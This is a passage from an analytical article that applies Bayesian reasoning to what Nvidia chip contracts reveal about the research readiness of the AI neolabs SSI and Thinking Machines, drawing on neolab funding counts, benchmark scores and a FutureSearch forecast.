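### Why similar contracts support different conclusions

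Thinking Machines already had a method that works at two sizes, so the open question is how much of its new computing will go to customers. For SSI, which has no customers, the question is whether its method works. A contract for Vera Rubin chips gives a different amount of evidence on each question.

Suppose an outsider begins with a 25% probability that SSI is ready for a large run. They think SSI would have an 80% chance of signing if it were ready and a 50% chance if it weren't, since Nvidia's offer was attractive either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the probability rises to 35%. For Thinking Machines, the outsider begins with a 70% probability that it will next scale up the method behind Inkling. They think a company with that plan would have an 80% chance of signing, and one that mainly expected more customers would have a 70% chance. The ratio is only 1.14, so the probability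 rises to 73%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the contract can be stronger evidence about SSI than about Thinking Machines, even though Thinking Machines remains more likely to be scaling a method it trusts. Most of the difference in the final probabilities comes from what the outsider believed before either company signed.

### What other neolabs suggest

One way to choose the starting probability is to look at similar companies. SSI and Thinking Machines are both neolabs, which are young, heavily funded AI companies that put long-term research before products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published any code, often as a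 research demonstration.

The number of neolabs depends heavily on the definition. Leonis Capital found 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, because it included companies working on robotics, scientific research and much else. Most of them had no revenue either. The average raised per company is about $790 million in both counts, so SSI's $8 billion is roughly ten times the average.

By this standard, it is normal for SSI to have no product after two years, and this isn't evidence that its research is going badly. Thinking Machines is in the minority that sells something. But the number of neolabs with a product is a poor substitute for what an outsider wants to know, the number that have found a new method that works at a large scale. Nobody has published that number, and a lab that had found such a method might keep quiet about it.

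The models neolabs have released so far are well behind the leading models. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, Inkling scores about 25. Beam 1.0, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, scores 30, and the fifth-best model scores 54. The labs behind Inkling and Beam were mostly following known methods with less money than their rivals, so their results may be a poor guide to how a lab trying something different will perform.

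FutureSearch accounted for the Nvidia deal in its forecast for SSI. The early end of its range for SSI's first frontier model is November 2027, which appears to mean about a 10% chance by then. A large run on the new chips could finish around that time. If half of such runs produced a frontier model, a 10% chance would imply about a one-in-five chance that SSI was ready to start such a run. This rough calculation suggests that forecasters who knew about the contract still thought SSI was probably searching.

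FutureSearch advises outsiders to watch the tone of the reporting on SSI, because SSI may never launch a product. The Globes report is a reason to be careful with that advice, since the tone was very excited in August and no model followed. More funding would also be weak evidence. Leonis Capital found that investors price neolabs partly by how eager other investors are, so SSI could raise its next round at a higher valuation because Nvidia joined the last one.
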